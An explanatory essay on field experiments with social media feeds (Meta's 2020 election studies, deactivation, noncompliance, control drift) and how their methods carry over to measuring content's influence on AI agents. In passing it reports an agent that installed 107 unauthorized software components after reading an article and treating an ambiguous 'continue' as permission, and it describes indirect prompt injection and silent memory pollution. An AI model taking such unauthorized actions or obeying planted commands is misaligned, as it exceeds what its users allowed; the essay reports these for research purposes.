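# What Field Experiments on Social Media Feeds Teach About Measuring the Influence of Content on AI Agents

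## What feed experiments measure, and what it would mean for an AI agent to be susceptible

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform shows a user. Since 2020, researchers have run large randomized experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X, Reddit and YouTube, changing what people saw and measuring whether their attitudes changed. The best-known experiments, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, mostly found no detectable change in political attitudes. Some others have found small changes, and researchers still dispute the reasons.

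AI agents now read much of the same material. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as browsing, reading messages or writing code, and during a task it may read a feed, a page of search results or a note from another agent. Recent experiments test how much such content changes what agents say and do, and most of their methods come from the experiments on people.

### How a platform assembles a feed

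A platform has far more posts than anyone could read, so software called the feed algorithm selects and orders the posts each user sees. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how this works on Facebook. The algorithm first gathers posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide for researchers, calls the full set of candidate posts the user's inventory. A lightweight model then cuts the inventory to about 500 posts, and other models predict how the user will react to each one. The system combines these predictions into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score.

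X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed that follows the same steps, except that it also looks for candidates among accounts the user does not follow. Its model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, from liking a post to muting its author, and adds them up:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The effect of the weights is easiest to see in an older version. When Twitter released its code in 2023, CSMaP, a New York University centre for research on social media and politics, reported an analyst's reading of the documentation that a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. With those weights, a post with a 40% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.027, or about 0.23. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32, so it ranks higher.

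Besides predicting engagement, Meta asks users in surveys whether a post was "worth your time", uses the answers in its predictions, and lowers the rank of posts that its models classify as problematic. A chronological feed has none of this ranking and shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

### Why observational data cannot show that a feed changed anyone

Suppose a survey finds that people whose feeds contain more partisan posts dislike the other party more. The posts may have caused the dislike, but people who already dislike the other party also tend to follow others who share that dislike.

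The algorithm adds to the problem because it learns from what users do. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes as input up to 1,000 posts from a member's past year, together with what the member did about each one. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily. Under a system like that, someone who grows angrier about politics for reasons unrelated to the platform will click on angrier posts and soon see more of them. The person has influenced the feed, but the resulting correlation looks just as it would if the feed had influenced the person. Other users' reactions also affect what someone sees. Meta explains that a post on Instagram ranks higher when many people have reacted well to it, so a shift in the public mood can change the feeds of people whose own behaviour has stayed the same.

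Statisticians can try to adjust for such things, but they need to know what the system showed each person and what it could have shown them but didn't, and outsiders seldom have that information. According to *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), the volume of exposure, the alternatives a user never saw and the visibility an algorithm gives a post are typically unobserved and "endogenous", meaning they depend partly on the behaviour under study.

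### Random assignment and the effect it estimates

Random assignment breaks the loop. If a lottery decides who gets which feed, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and a later difference too large to be chance must come from the feed. Platforms routinely do this in A/B tests. Hertel and colleagues report that LinkedIn's new ranking model raised time spent by 2.10% over the old one in such tests, which is good evidence about time spent but not about anyone's opinions. Piccardi and colleagues call experiments on the platform itself the gold standard, since people see the posts where they normally would. A laboratory copy of a platform gives the researcher more control but is less realistic.

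Besides assigning feeds at random, researchers have to state their estimand, the exact quantity they mean to estimate. This includes what change they are measuring, compared with what, for whom and over what time. "The effect of the algorithm" is too vague to be an estimand because it leaves open whether the comparison is with a chronological feed or with no Facebook at all, and whether the effect is among volunteers or all users. The direction of the switch can also matter. A 2023 experiment on X found that turning the algorithm on moved some political opinions, while turning it off did not produce a matching change.

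Suppose a random half of 2,000 volunteers get a chronological feed for two months, while the other half keep the algorithmic one. At the end, everyone rates both parties on 100-point feeling thermometers. Each person's affective polarization is their rating of their own party minus their rating of the other. It averages 49 points in the chronological group and 50 in the algorithmic group. The difference of −1 point estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned the chronological feed, whether or not everyone assigned to it actually saw it.

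Perhaps 200 people in the chronological group switched back to the old feed. They still count as members of the chronological group because people who switch back probably differ from those who don't, and dropping them would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed. The complier effect, which is the average effect on people whose exposure the assignment changed, is a separate estimand and requires further assumptions.

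To compare results across different scales, researchers usually divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the effect is −1/25, or −0.04 standard deviations. This standardized figure can mislead when the readers are agents. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites evidence that agents may vary less than people do. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the same one-point change becomes −0.2 standard deviations, five times as large. And if a researcher asks one model the same question a hundred times, the spread reflects randomness in the model's output rather than disagreement among a hundred people. Agent studies should therefore report the raw change as well.

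### From assignment to inference

An effect can disappear at any step between random assignment and the conclusion. Assignment determines what a participant is supposed to see, while exposure is the content they actually take in. Exposure may be much less than assigned because people skip days, stop scrolling early, or read the news elsewhere. Other content also replaces any post that is removed, and Piccardi and colleagues advise researchers to record what participants saw in its place.

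The response comes next, and it is a change in whatever the researchers chose to measure. A participant's mood may shift while their vote does not. A response may or may not persist after the experiment ends. It may also spread to others, as when someone with a changed feed posts differently and a friend in the comparison group reads the posts. Methodologists call this interference, and it makes the comparison harder to interpret because the untreated group has received some of the treatment. Experiments that change one person's feed at a time also cannot show what would happen if everybody's feed changed together. Piccardi and colleagues say their method, which alters feeds through an extension in each participant's browser, cannot answer that question.

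The last step is inference. With 1,000 people in each group and a spread of 25 points, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.1 points between the groups in the invented experiment. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate of −1 therefore runs from roughly −3.2 to +1.2. Because the data are compatible with a fall of about three points or a small rise, they don't show that the feed had no effect. A result near zero also doesn't identify the step responsible, since people may have read the new posts and been unaffected, or may hardly have seen them.

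### Where AI agents meet content

A language model receives text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, tools and memory, and assembles its context, which is everything the model reads before each step. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) treats the parts of the harness as variables an experimenter can change one at a time, since outside content enters through several of them.

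Some AI agents read actual social media feeds. Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents there. Personal assistants built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, can run on a timer to check email, news feeds and social sites. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that in a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, content read during these background checks entered the same session as the owner's conversation, although the owner might never see it.

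An agent sees search results as titles, addresses and short extracts, and uses these to choose what to open and cite. It also receives messages from other agents. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one agent tried to change another's beliefs over a 30-turn conversation, and the beliefs shifted. Such contact may become common. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants "billions of Muses in a network", referring to the company's Muse assistants (Yildirim, 2026, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*). The harness also stores memories, which are notes from earlier sessions that it later puts back into the context. A memory may record a fact about the user or something the agent once read.

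Agents are in one respect easier to study than people, because a researcher who controls the harness can log every word that goes into the model. Researchers studying a live platform don't have this advantage. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, could log what Moltbook's agents posted, but they had no feasible way to log what the agents were shown and could not see the private files in which owners configure them. Even a full log records only what was available to influence the agent, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, model exposure and influence as two separate networks.

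Observational data poses the same problem for studies of AI agents. In February 2026, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou) described Moltbook as a place of "interaction without influence", where agents ignored feedback and did not adapt to those they talked with. The same month, *MoltNet* (2026) reported that agents posted more after one of their posts drew many upvotes, and that early hostility in a thread raised conflict in later replies. The two studies measured different things and could both be right. But hostile replies may follow hostile posts because some topics provoke hostility from the start, and no amount of scraped data can fully separate that from contagion. Simulating the feed doesn't solve this by itself. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks the source of every post its agents see, but still treats the links between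 exposure and belief as associations. Researchers have begun to run controlled comparisons of agents reading feeds, including a preregistered one in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026).

### Agent susceptibility

Agent susceptibility is the change in an agent's statements or actions caused by a given dose of given content, compared with the same agent without it. The dose is the measured amount of that kind of content: a number of posts, say, or a share of the feed. In symbols, for content *c* at dose *d* and an outcome *Y*,

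S(c, d) = E[Y with dose d of c] − E[Y without c]

where E stands for the average over repeated runs. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a post. A researcher can come much closer with an agent, by starting it twice from the same state. Because outputs vary from run to run, each version still needs many repetitions. Hagar paired every run that included a memory about the user with a run on the same model, question and order of search results that had no memory. One of the memories recorded that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. This was placebo content, there to check whether the mere presence of a memory changed anything; averaged across the six models, it had no detectable effect.

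Others have defined similar quantities. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities of a model's answers and actions before and after text has accumulated in its context. For a given question, *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives each context a "persuasion score" for how far the model's answers with that context differ from its answers averaged over all contexts. The question's "susceptibility score" is the mean of these scores, and *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) uses the same definition.

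That measure suits the study of how models weigh context against what they already know, but it doesn't show which way a context moves the answer. If a model says yes half the time on average, a context that raises this to 80% scores 0.19 (in nats, a unit of information), and so does a context that lowers it to 20%. An experimenter therefore can't use the score alone to find out whether posts against a policy turn an agent against it. The averaging also discards information about how much content the agent saw.

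Susceptibility is different from falling for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides a command in content such as a web page so that the agent will carry it out. An agent that complies has failed at security because it treated a stranger's text as an order. Susceptibility concerns content that gives the agent no orders, including false claims planted by a manipulator if they work as information. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case with no attacker. An agent at a university lab installed 107 unauthorized software components after the lab's head forwarded it an ordinary article about a developer tool. The article may have made the difference, but the agent had recommended the same tool six hours earlier, and it took an ambiguous "continue" from the lab's head as permission. Cuadros and Maiga accept that a single case cannot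 show what would have happened without the article.

The definition also excludes changes made by training. Training changes the model itself and so affects every later run, whereas content in the context has an effect only while the harness supplies it. A memory file can return something the agent read on Monday to its context on Friday, but not once the file is deleted. Training still affects how susceptible a model is. In one model that Du and colleagues examined closely, susceptibility scores were lower for questions about people and places that appeared often in the training data.

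The human experiments are useful for designing studies of agents, because researchers must choose a comparison, verify exposure and account for chance whether the reader is a person or an agent. But they are a poor guide to the size of effects in agents. A person brings years of habit and many other sources to a feed, while an agent may have little on the subject in its context beyond the text being tested. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* also cautions that researchers cannot assume people and agents respond by the same mechanisms.

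## The comparison condition in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

A feed experiment estimates the difference between two feeds, so its result depends on the comparison feed as much as on the new one. In the best-known experiments, the comparison was the ordinary Facebook or Instagram feed, as Meta ranked it in the autumn of 2020. Meta changed that ranking during the experiments, and researchers still disagree about how much this matters.

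### The two experiments

Both experiments were part of a partnership between Meta's researchers and 17 outside academics. In August 2020, Meta put survey invitations at the top of people's feeds. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. The researchers weighted the results by traits such as predicted ideology and number of friends to make them more representative of users in general.

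*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared a chronological feed with the default algorithm among about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The same lead authors ran a second experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, removing reshared posts (those a friend, group or page passes on from someone else) from the treatment group's feeds. The researchers expected both changes to reduce polarization.

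Both changed what people saw, as the Facebook figures in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) and Iyer's primer show. "Like-minded" sources share the user's political leaning, and "cross-cutting" sources have the opposite leaning.

| Facebook | Default algorithm (control) | Chronological feed | No reshared posts |
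|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent, against the average US user | 73% more | 37% more | 64% more |
| Political content | 13.5% of the feed | up 15.2% | down nearly 20% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% of the feed | up 68.8% | down 30.6% |
| Content from like-minded sources | 53.7% of the feed | 48.1% | 51.1% |
| Content from cross-cutting sources | 20.7% of the feed | 18.7% | 19.7% |

The chronological feed also cut uncivil posts on Facebook by 43%, from a base of 3.2%. The changes were smaller on Instagram, where political content rose by 4.8% and untrustworthy content by 22.1%.

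The volunteers were heavy users, so even the chronological group spent more time on Facebook than the average American user. Its members spent 1.37 times as much time there as the average user, and the control group spent 1.73 times as much, so the chronological group spent about 21% less time than the control group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Iyer gives the decrease as 73%, but that is how much more time the control group spent than the average user. A blog post titled *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* suggests that the decline reinforced itself, because people who log in less also post less, receive fewer likes and comments, and then log in even less.

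The content figures are shares of what each person saw, so they don't account for the fall in time spent. If the number of posts people saw fell in proportion to their time, the chronological group saw about 9% fewer political posts in total (1.152 × 0.79 = 0.91), even though politics took up more of the feed. It would still have seen about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources. Whether this experiment raised or lowered the dose of politics therefore depends on whether dose means the share of political posts in the feed or the number seen.

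None of this detectably changed political attitudes. Cunningham (2023) puts the 95% confidence intervals for affective polarization at about ±0.03 standard deviations, with point estimates closer to zero. If scores on the thermometer scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.03 standard deviations is three quarters of a point. The researchers also found no detectable effect on issue polarization or self-reported turnout.

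The one exception was the experiment that removed reshares, where news knowledge fell by 0.07 standard deviations. Andrew Guess, the lead author, explains in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that reshared posts carry misinformation, but more of them come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing them all took away more good information than bad.

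### What a chronological feed leaves in place

In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, Iyer and Schroeder (2023) argue that a chronological feed is a poor baseline for judging whether Facebook's algorithm protects people from untrustworthy content. (Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, is not the Prithvi Iyer who wrote the primer.) Facebook's inventory of candidate posts is meant to be ranked, so it includes posts from every group a user has joined and every page they follow. Removing the ranking also removes the penalty on accounts that post constantly to get attention. A chronological feed made up only of friends' original posts would probably have performed very differently.

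Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, raised a related objection about timing in an interview for an article that Stars and Stripes carried. She argued that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups, which would have flooded a chronological feed with problematic posts. If so, the chronological group's feeds still reflected years spent on the older system. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the project, accepts a broader version of this limit, saying that the finding "cannot tell us what the world would have been like" without 10 to 15 years of social media.

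Haugen also pointed out that Meta had introduced some of its most aggressive election protections in the months before the vote. If so, the control group had an unusually cautious version of the algorithm from the first day of the experiment.

### The emergency changes

Meta changed the algorithm again while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the company made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed in that period, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Many were meant to limit claims of voter fraud after the election on 3 November.

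Only some of these measures have been described publicly. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Under one method, proportional demotion, Facebook reduced a post's reach by a percentage equal to its software's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement, so a post judged 70% likely to be hate speech lost 70% of its distribution. Other measures demoted publishers with low quality scores and posts containing keywords linked to claims of voter fraud. Meta withdrew the keyword measure on 30 November and several others in December, then brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. The control feed therefore changed more than once in three months.

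To estimate the size of the change, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of links shared on Facebook. They counted views of news from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reliable or unreliable. From 3 November, the unreliable outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the gap that Guess and colleagues had found between the two feeds.

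They describe that gap as untrustworthy content being 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, while the project's own summary says it was 68.8% higher in the chronological one. These are the same difference. Untrustworthy content made up 2.6% of the algorithmic feed and about 4.4% of the chronological feed, a gap of 1.8 percentage points:

1.79 ÷ 2.6 = 68.8% (relative to the algorithmic feed)

1.79 ÷ 4.39 = 40.8% (relative to the chronological feed)

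The remaining tenth of a point is due to rounding. In general, if one value is higher than another by a fraction *r*, the second is lower than the first by *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees them in separate articles could easily think the results conflict, and "68.8% more" sounds much worse than "1.8 points more".

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference between the feeds the emergency measures could explain. The chronological feed contained 68.8% more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic feed, so the algorithmic feed's share of such content was 0.59 times the chronological feed's. If the measures multiplied the algorithmic feed's share by 0.76 for the whole experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been 0.59 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 times the chronological feed's, and the chronological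 feed would have contained only 28% more untrustworthy content. If the measures applied only from 3 November, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the figure is about 46%. To explain the whole difference, the measures would have had to cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 41% throughout the experiment.

Bagchi and colleagues are therefore probably right that the published figure overstates the effect of the everyday algorithm, though on these assumptions the direction of the effect stays the same. The assumptions could err in favor of either side. Guess and colleagues classed sources as untrustworthy using reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, and the two metrics may not change together. The chronological feed may also have changed, because the emergency measures affected which groups Facebook recommended and what other people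 saw and could pass on. The 24% drop comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge, a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the emergency measures' effect.

### What the randomized comparison still shows

Jackson reports that the researchers who ran the experiment stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had presented the results more cautiously than Meta did. They had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. They maintain that the emergency changes affect how far the findings generalize, but that the randomized comparison remains valid.

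That is correct. The study assigned people to feeds at random, and the emergency changes didn't alter the assignment. The difference between the groups is therefore still a sound estimate of the effect of a chronological feed compared with the succession of algorithmic feeds that Meta ran that autumn. But most people who read about the study wanted to know what Facebook's algorithm normally does, and on that question the critics have the stronger argument. Guess and colleagues' abstract refers only to "the default algorithms" and doesn't mention that the default was changing.

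The dispute matters less for the attitude results. According to Cunningham, participants answered the attitude questions after about a month and a half of treatment on average, around 8 November. Much of what they had seen by then dated from before the post-election changes. Untrustworthy posts were also a small part of either feed, so a somewhat larger gap between the feeds might not have visibly changed attitudes. Haugen's point about the measures introduced before the election is harder to answer, because those measures were in place from the start and comparing the periods before and after 3 November cannot detect them.

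Repeating the study cannot settle the matter. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that replication is impossible even in principle because Facebook and Instagram have changed so much since 2020. Researchers call this a problem of temporal validity, meaning that a result from one period may not hold in the next. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) add in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that using such an experiment to judge a platform's past influence requires assuming that the effect has kept the same size and direction since the platform began.

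Meta was less careful in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), which presented the papers as shedding "new light on the claim" that the company's algorithms keep people divided. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarization, though few critics had said that they did so alone.

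### Independence by permission

The outside academics depended on Meta to tell them what it was doing to the control feed, although formally they had a good deal of independence. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

The project also had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who sat in on about 350 online meetings. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the work was trustworthy but should not be a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta paid for the study and kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen,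 but they couldn't load the data on their own computers. Meta also refused to let them invent new kinds of feed, so they could test a chronological feed but not, say, one designed to reduce hostility.

In one case Wagner describes, a team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta declined. After the journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that such data would have been possible; another team was already using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or reticence. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

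That is a serious weakness when the control condition can change, since outsiders can't ask precise questions about changes they haven't heard of. It does not explain everything about the emergency measures, because *The Wall Street Journal* had described some of them in October 2020. The public still doesn't know when most of the measures began and ended. A congressional committee received a full list with dates but did not publish it.

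Jackson argues that legislators should force platforms to open up to researchers, since science cannot depend on the goodwill of the company it studies. But without Meta's permission, the experiments would not have happened. Even Bagchi and colleagues, whose study Meta had no part in, relied on data the company had chosen to share, and by 2024 Meta had not updated that dataset for two years. They make a narrower proposal, that platforms consistently disclose major changes to their algorithms, which would have prevented much of this dispute. The academics had registered their experiment in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. With a dated list of those changes, anyone could have compared the two feeds before and after each one.

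### When the control is an AI model

A researcher who tests an agent through a company's servers also risks control drift, in which the comparison condition changes during the experiment. The provider may update the model partway through, and the same model name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a stored memory makes an agent cite a certain newspaper. The researcher runs all the trials without the memory on Monday, and the agent cites the newspaper in 24% of answers. The provider updates the model on Wednesday, and the researcher runs the trials with the memory on Friday. If the updated model cites the newspaper in 40% of answers with or without the memory, the memory will appear to raise the citation rate by 16 percentage points when it has no effect.

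Running the trials in random order removes this error. If half the trials of each kind fall before the update, both conditions average about 32% and the difference is close to zero. But the researcher still doesn't know which version of the model the result describes. If a memory raises citation by 10 points in the old version and 30 in the new one, the measured effect will be 20 points, which is true of neither. Guess and colleagues' result has the same limitation.

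Hagar's experiment, run in October 2026 with a software framework called TRACE, shows how much of this a researcher can control. TRACE can randomize the order of trials using a recorded seed, so that others can reproduce the order. It fixes the harness at a single release and stops it from loading instruction files found on the researcher's computer. For every run, it also records the model requested and the model the provider reports having used. A provider could still alter a model without changing its name, so it makes sense to spread control trials over the whole period and check whether their results shift.

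Hagar also fixed the search results. Six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: nine balanced between left, centre and right, and one promoting a false claim or conspiracy theory. The agent could open saved copies of the articles but could not access the live web. Hagar tested ten memory conditions, including one with no memory, and ran each combination of model, question and memory condition ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

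Some of the memories were a single sentence saying that the user liked to read a particular publisher. That sentence made the publisher more likely to be among the first three sources cited, by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 points for right-leaning ones (95% confidence interval 34 to 44). In the right-leaning condition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna went from citing the publisher in 8% of answers to citing it in 58%. The Claude models already cited about seven of the ten articles without any memory, so the sentence mostly moved the preferred publisher up their citation list.

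These effects are far larger than any in the Facebook experiments, but they concern a different kind of outcome. An assistant can reasonably act on a user's stated taste, and citing a newspaper is not a change of political attitude. TRACE also keeps conditions constant in a harness other than the one inside ChatGPT or Claude's own products, and Hagar cautions that the findings may not carry over to those products. Guess and colleagues did not control the feed in this way, but they tested the one people really used.

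### Placebo content as a second control

Hagar's experiment used runs with no memory as one control and runs with a placebo memory about the user's houseplant as another. The model received the placebo in the same place and format as the other memories. The placebo had no detectable effect on average, so the large effects of the publisher memories must come from their content.

The choice between the two controls still affected one result. Compared with no memory, a memory that the user was a Democrat moved the first three citations to the left by 0.035 on a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). That shift was too small to distinguish from chance (95% interval −0.072 to 0.002). Compared with the houseplant memory, the shift was 0.05 and the interval excluded zero (−0.09 to −0.02). The houseplant memory had apparently moved the citations slightly to the right, by an amount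 too small to detect on its own but large enough to affect whether the Democrat memory's small effect could be distinguished from chance. Experimenters should therefore decide before they start which control the main comparison will use, and report the results for both.

A placebo also has to resemble the treatment it controls for. The houseplant sentence has eight words and is a fair match for "The user identifies as a Democrat." It is a poorer match for the memory about distrust of the media, which has 23 words and contains two ideas, that the user distrusts mainstream outlets and that they are developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With that memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The houseplant control cannot show which of the two ideas was responsible. A better placebo would be equally long and describe a user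 who, for example, distrusts restaurant reviews and is developing a theory about local bus timetables.

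## Whether the assigned content reaches the reader

Researchers can't make anyone read the feed they assign. A browser extension that reorders the feed on a laptop doesn't change the same feed on a phone. An AI agent may finish its task without opening a waiting message. The received dose is then smaller than the assigned dose, and the intention-to-treat effect averages over participants who saw the content and those who didn't.

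### The complier effect

In the invented experiment described earlier, 200 of the 1,000 people in the chronological group switched back, and the group's affective polarization ended one point below the control group's. If the assignment changed nothing for those 200, the other 800 produced the whole difference. Their average change, called the complier effect, was then −1 ÷ 0.8 = −1.25 points.

In many real experiments, some people in the control group get the treatment anyway. *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from EGAP, a network of field researchers, sorts participants into four types. Compliers take the treatment only if they are assigned to it. Always-takers take it and never-takers avoid it, whatever their assignment. Defiers do the opposite of their assignment.

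Assignment doesn't change the exposure of always-takers or never-takers, so it shouldn't change their outcomes either. If there are no defiers, the whole intention-to-treat effect comes from the compliers, and it equals their share of the sample multiplied by the complier effect. Nobody can tell which individuals are compliers, but their share is easy to estimate. Compliers and always-takers make up the exposed part of the treatment group, while the exposed part of the control group contains only always-takers. Subtracting one share from the other leaves the compliers:

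complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share exposed in treatment group − share exposed in control group)

In EGAP's example, 90% of the treatment group and 10% of the control group take the treatment, and the groups' average outcomes are 50 and 10. The complier effect is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in take-up, or 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Simply comparing everyone who took the treatment with everyone who didn't gives 20 instead of 50 in EGAP's simulated data, because the never-takers have high scores for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

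Besides random assignment and the absence of interference, the formula assumes that assignment affects the outcome only by changing exposure (the exclusion restriction) and that there are no defiers. In *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved that the formula works under these conditions and noted that random assignment does not guarantee the exclusion restriction. They also showed that with defiers, the difference between the groups can be zero or negative even when the treatment benefits everybody. Data alone cannot confirm either assumption, so researchers have to argue for both in each case.

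Dividing by the share of compliers enlarges the margin of error by about the same factor as the estimate, so a result that could be due to chance before the correction could still be due to chance after it. Hartman and Huang (2023), in *Improving precision through design and analysis in experiments with noncompliance*, calculate that an experiment with 10% uptake needs 100 times as many participants as one with full uptake to be equally precise. The division also magnifies small violations of the exclusion restriction. If an invitation by itself shifts opinion by 0.01 standard deviations, 10% uptake turns that into an error of 0.1 standard deviations.

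### Paying people to leave Facebook

Removing a platform entirely is the largest change in dose a researcher can make. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the election, all of whom spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The experiment was part of the same partnership with Meta as the feed experiments. A random 27% of participants were offered $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the US election. The others were offered $25 to deactivate for only the first week, which made the two groups' experiences more alike and left five weeks in which they differed.

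Most participants did as they had agreed. About 90% had used the platform on a typical day before the experiment, and 15–20% of the deactivation group still did during the five weeks. Relative to the control group, use fell by roughly 83%. Allcott and colleagues counted days of use, so someone who logged in on half as many days as the average control participant counts as half treated. Their main results estimate the effect of never using the platform, compared with using it as often as the control group, among people whom $150 persuaded to leave (the complier effect). The intention-to-treat effects are about a sixth smaller. These results don't show what would happen if people halved their use, and EGAP warns that the standard method gives biased estimates when participants take part of a dose.

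The compliers are also an unusual group. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than two in a thousand ended up in the main sample.

### What replaced the lost time

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports app use among participants who let the researchers track their phones. The control group spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app and 16 in the Instagram app. People who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps and 1 more on news apps, which together replaced about a quarter of the lost time. People who left Instagram also spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social apps. When all kinds of app are counted, other apps took up most of the time freed from Facebook and all of the time freed from Instagram. The study also found that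 people who left Facebook felt slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Participants who left Facebook or Instagram did not make up for the lost political news elsewhere. They reported getting political information from other sources, such as television and news sites, about 25 times a week, compared with 26 in the control group. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people had been reading some of those outlets through the platforms.

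Politics was a small share of what people saw on Facebook. The 2025 analysis cites about 6% as the political share of content viewed there in 2020, and the share was 13.5% in the control group of Guess and colleagues' feed experiment. If people spend about as long on a political post as on any other, 43 minutes of Facebook contains between two and a half and six minutes of politics. Leaving Facebook therefore changes someone's day much more than it changes how much politics they see during a presidential campaign.

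### Effects on knowledge, polarization and votes

Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of political knowledge, but the index combined two opposite changes. Participants became worse at telling recent news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations, and may have become better at recognizing misinformation, by 0.042. For example, fewer knew that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, and fewer believed that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. News knowledge had fallen similarly in the feed experiment that removed reshared posts.

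Affective polarization fell by 0.031 standard deviations on Facebook, about as much as it rises in the United States in a year and a half. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.062 to just below zero, which many studies would call significant. But testing many outcomes produces some apparent effects by chance, so Allcott and colleagues had preregistered a stricter rule. They would call a result significant only if its Q-value, which adjusts the P-value for the number of tests, was below 0.05. For affective polarization on Facebook, P was 0.049 and Q was 0.189. The Instagram estimate was almost identical and also missed the threshold. For issue polarization, the intervals on both platforms excluded effects larger than 0.04 in either direction.

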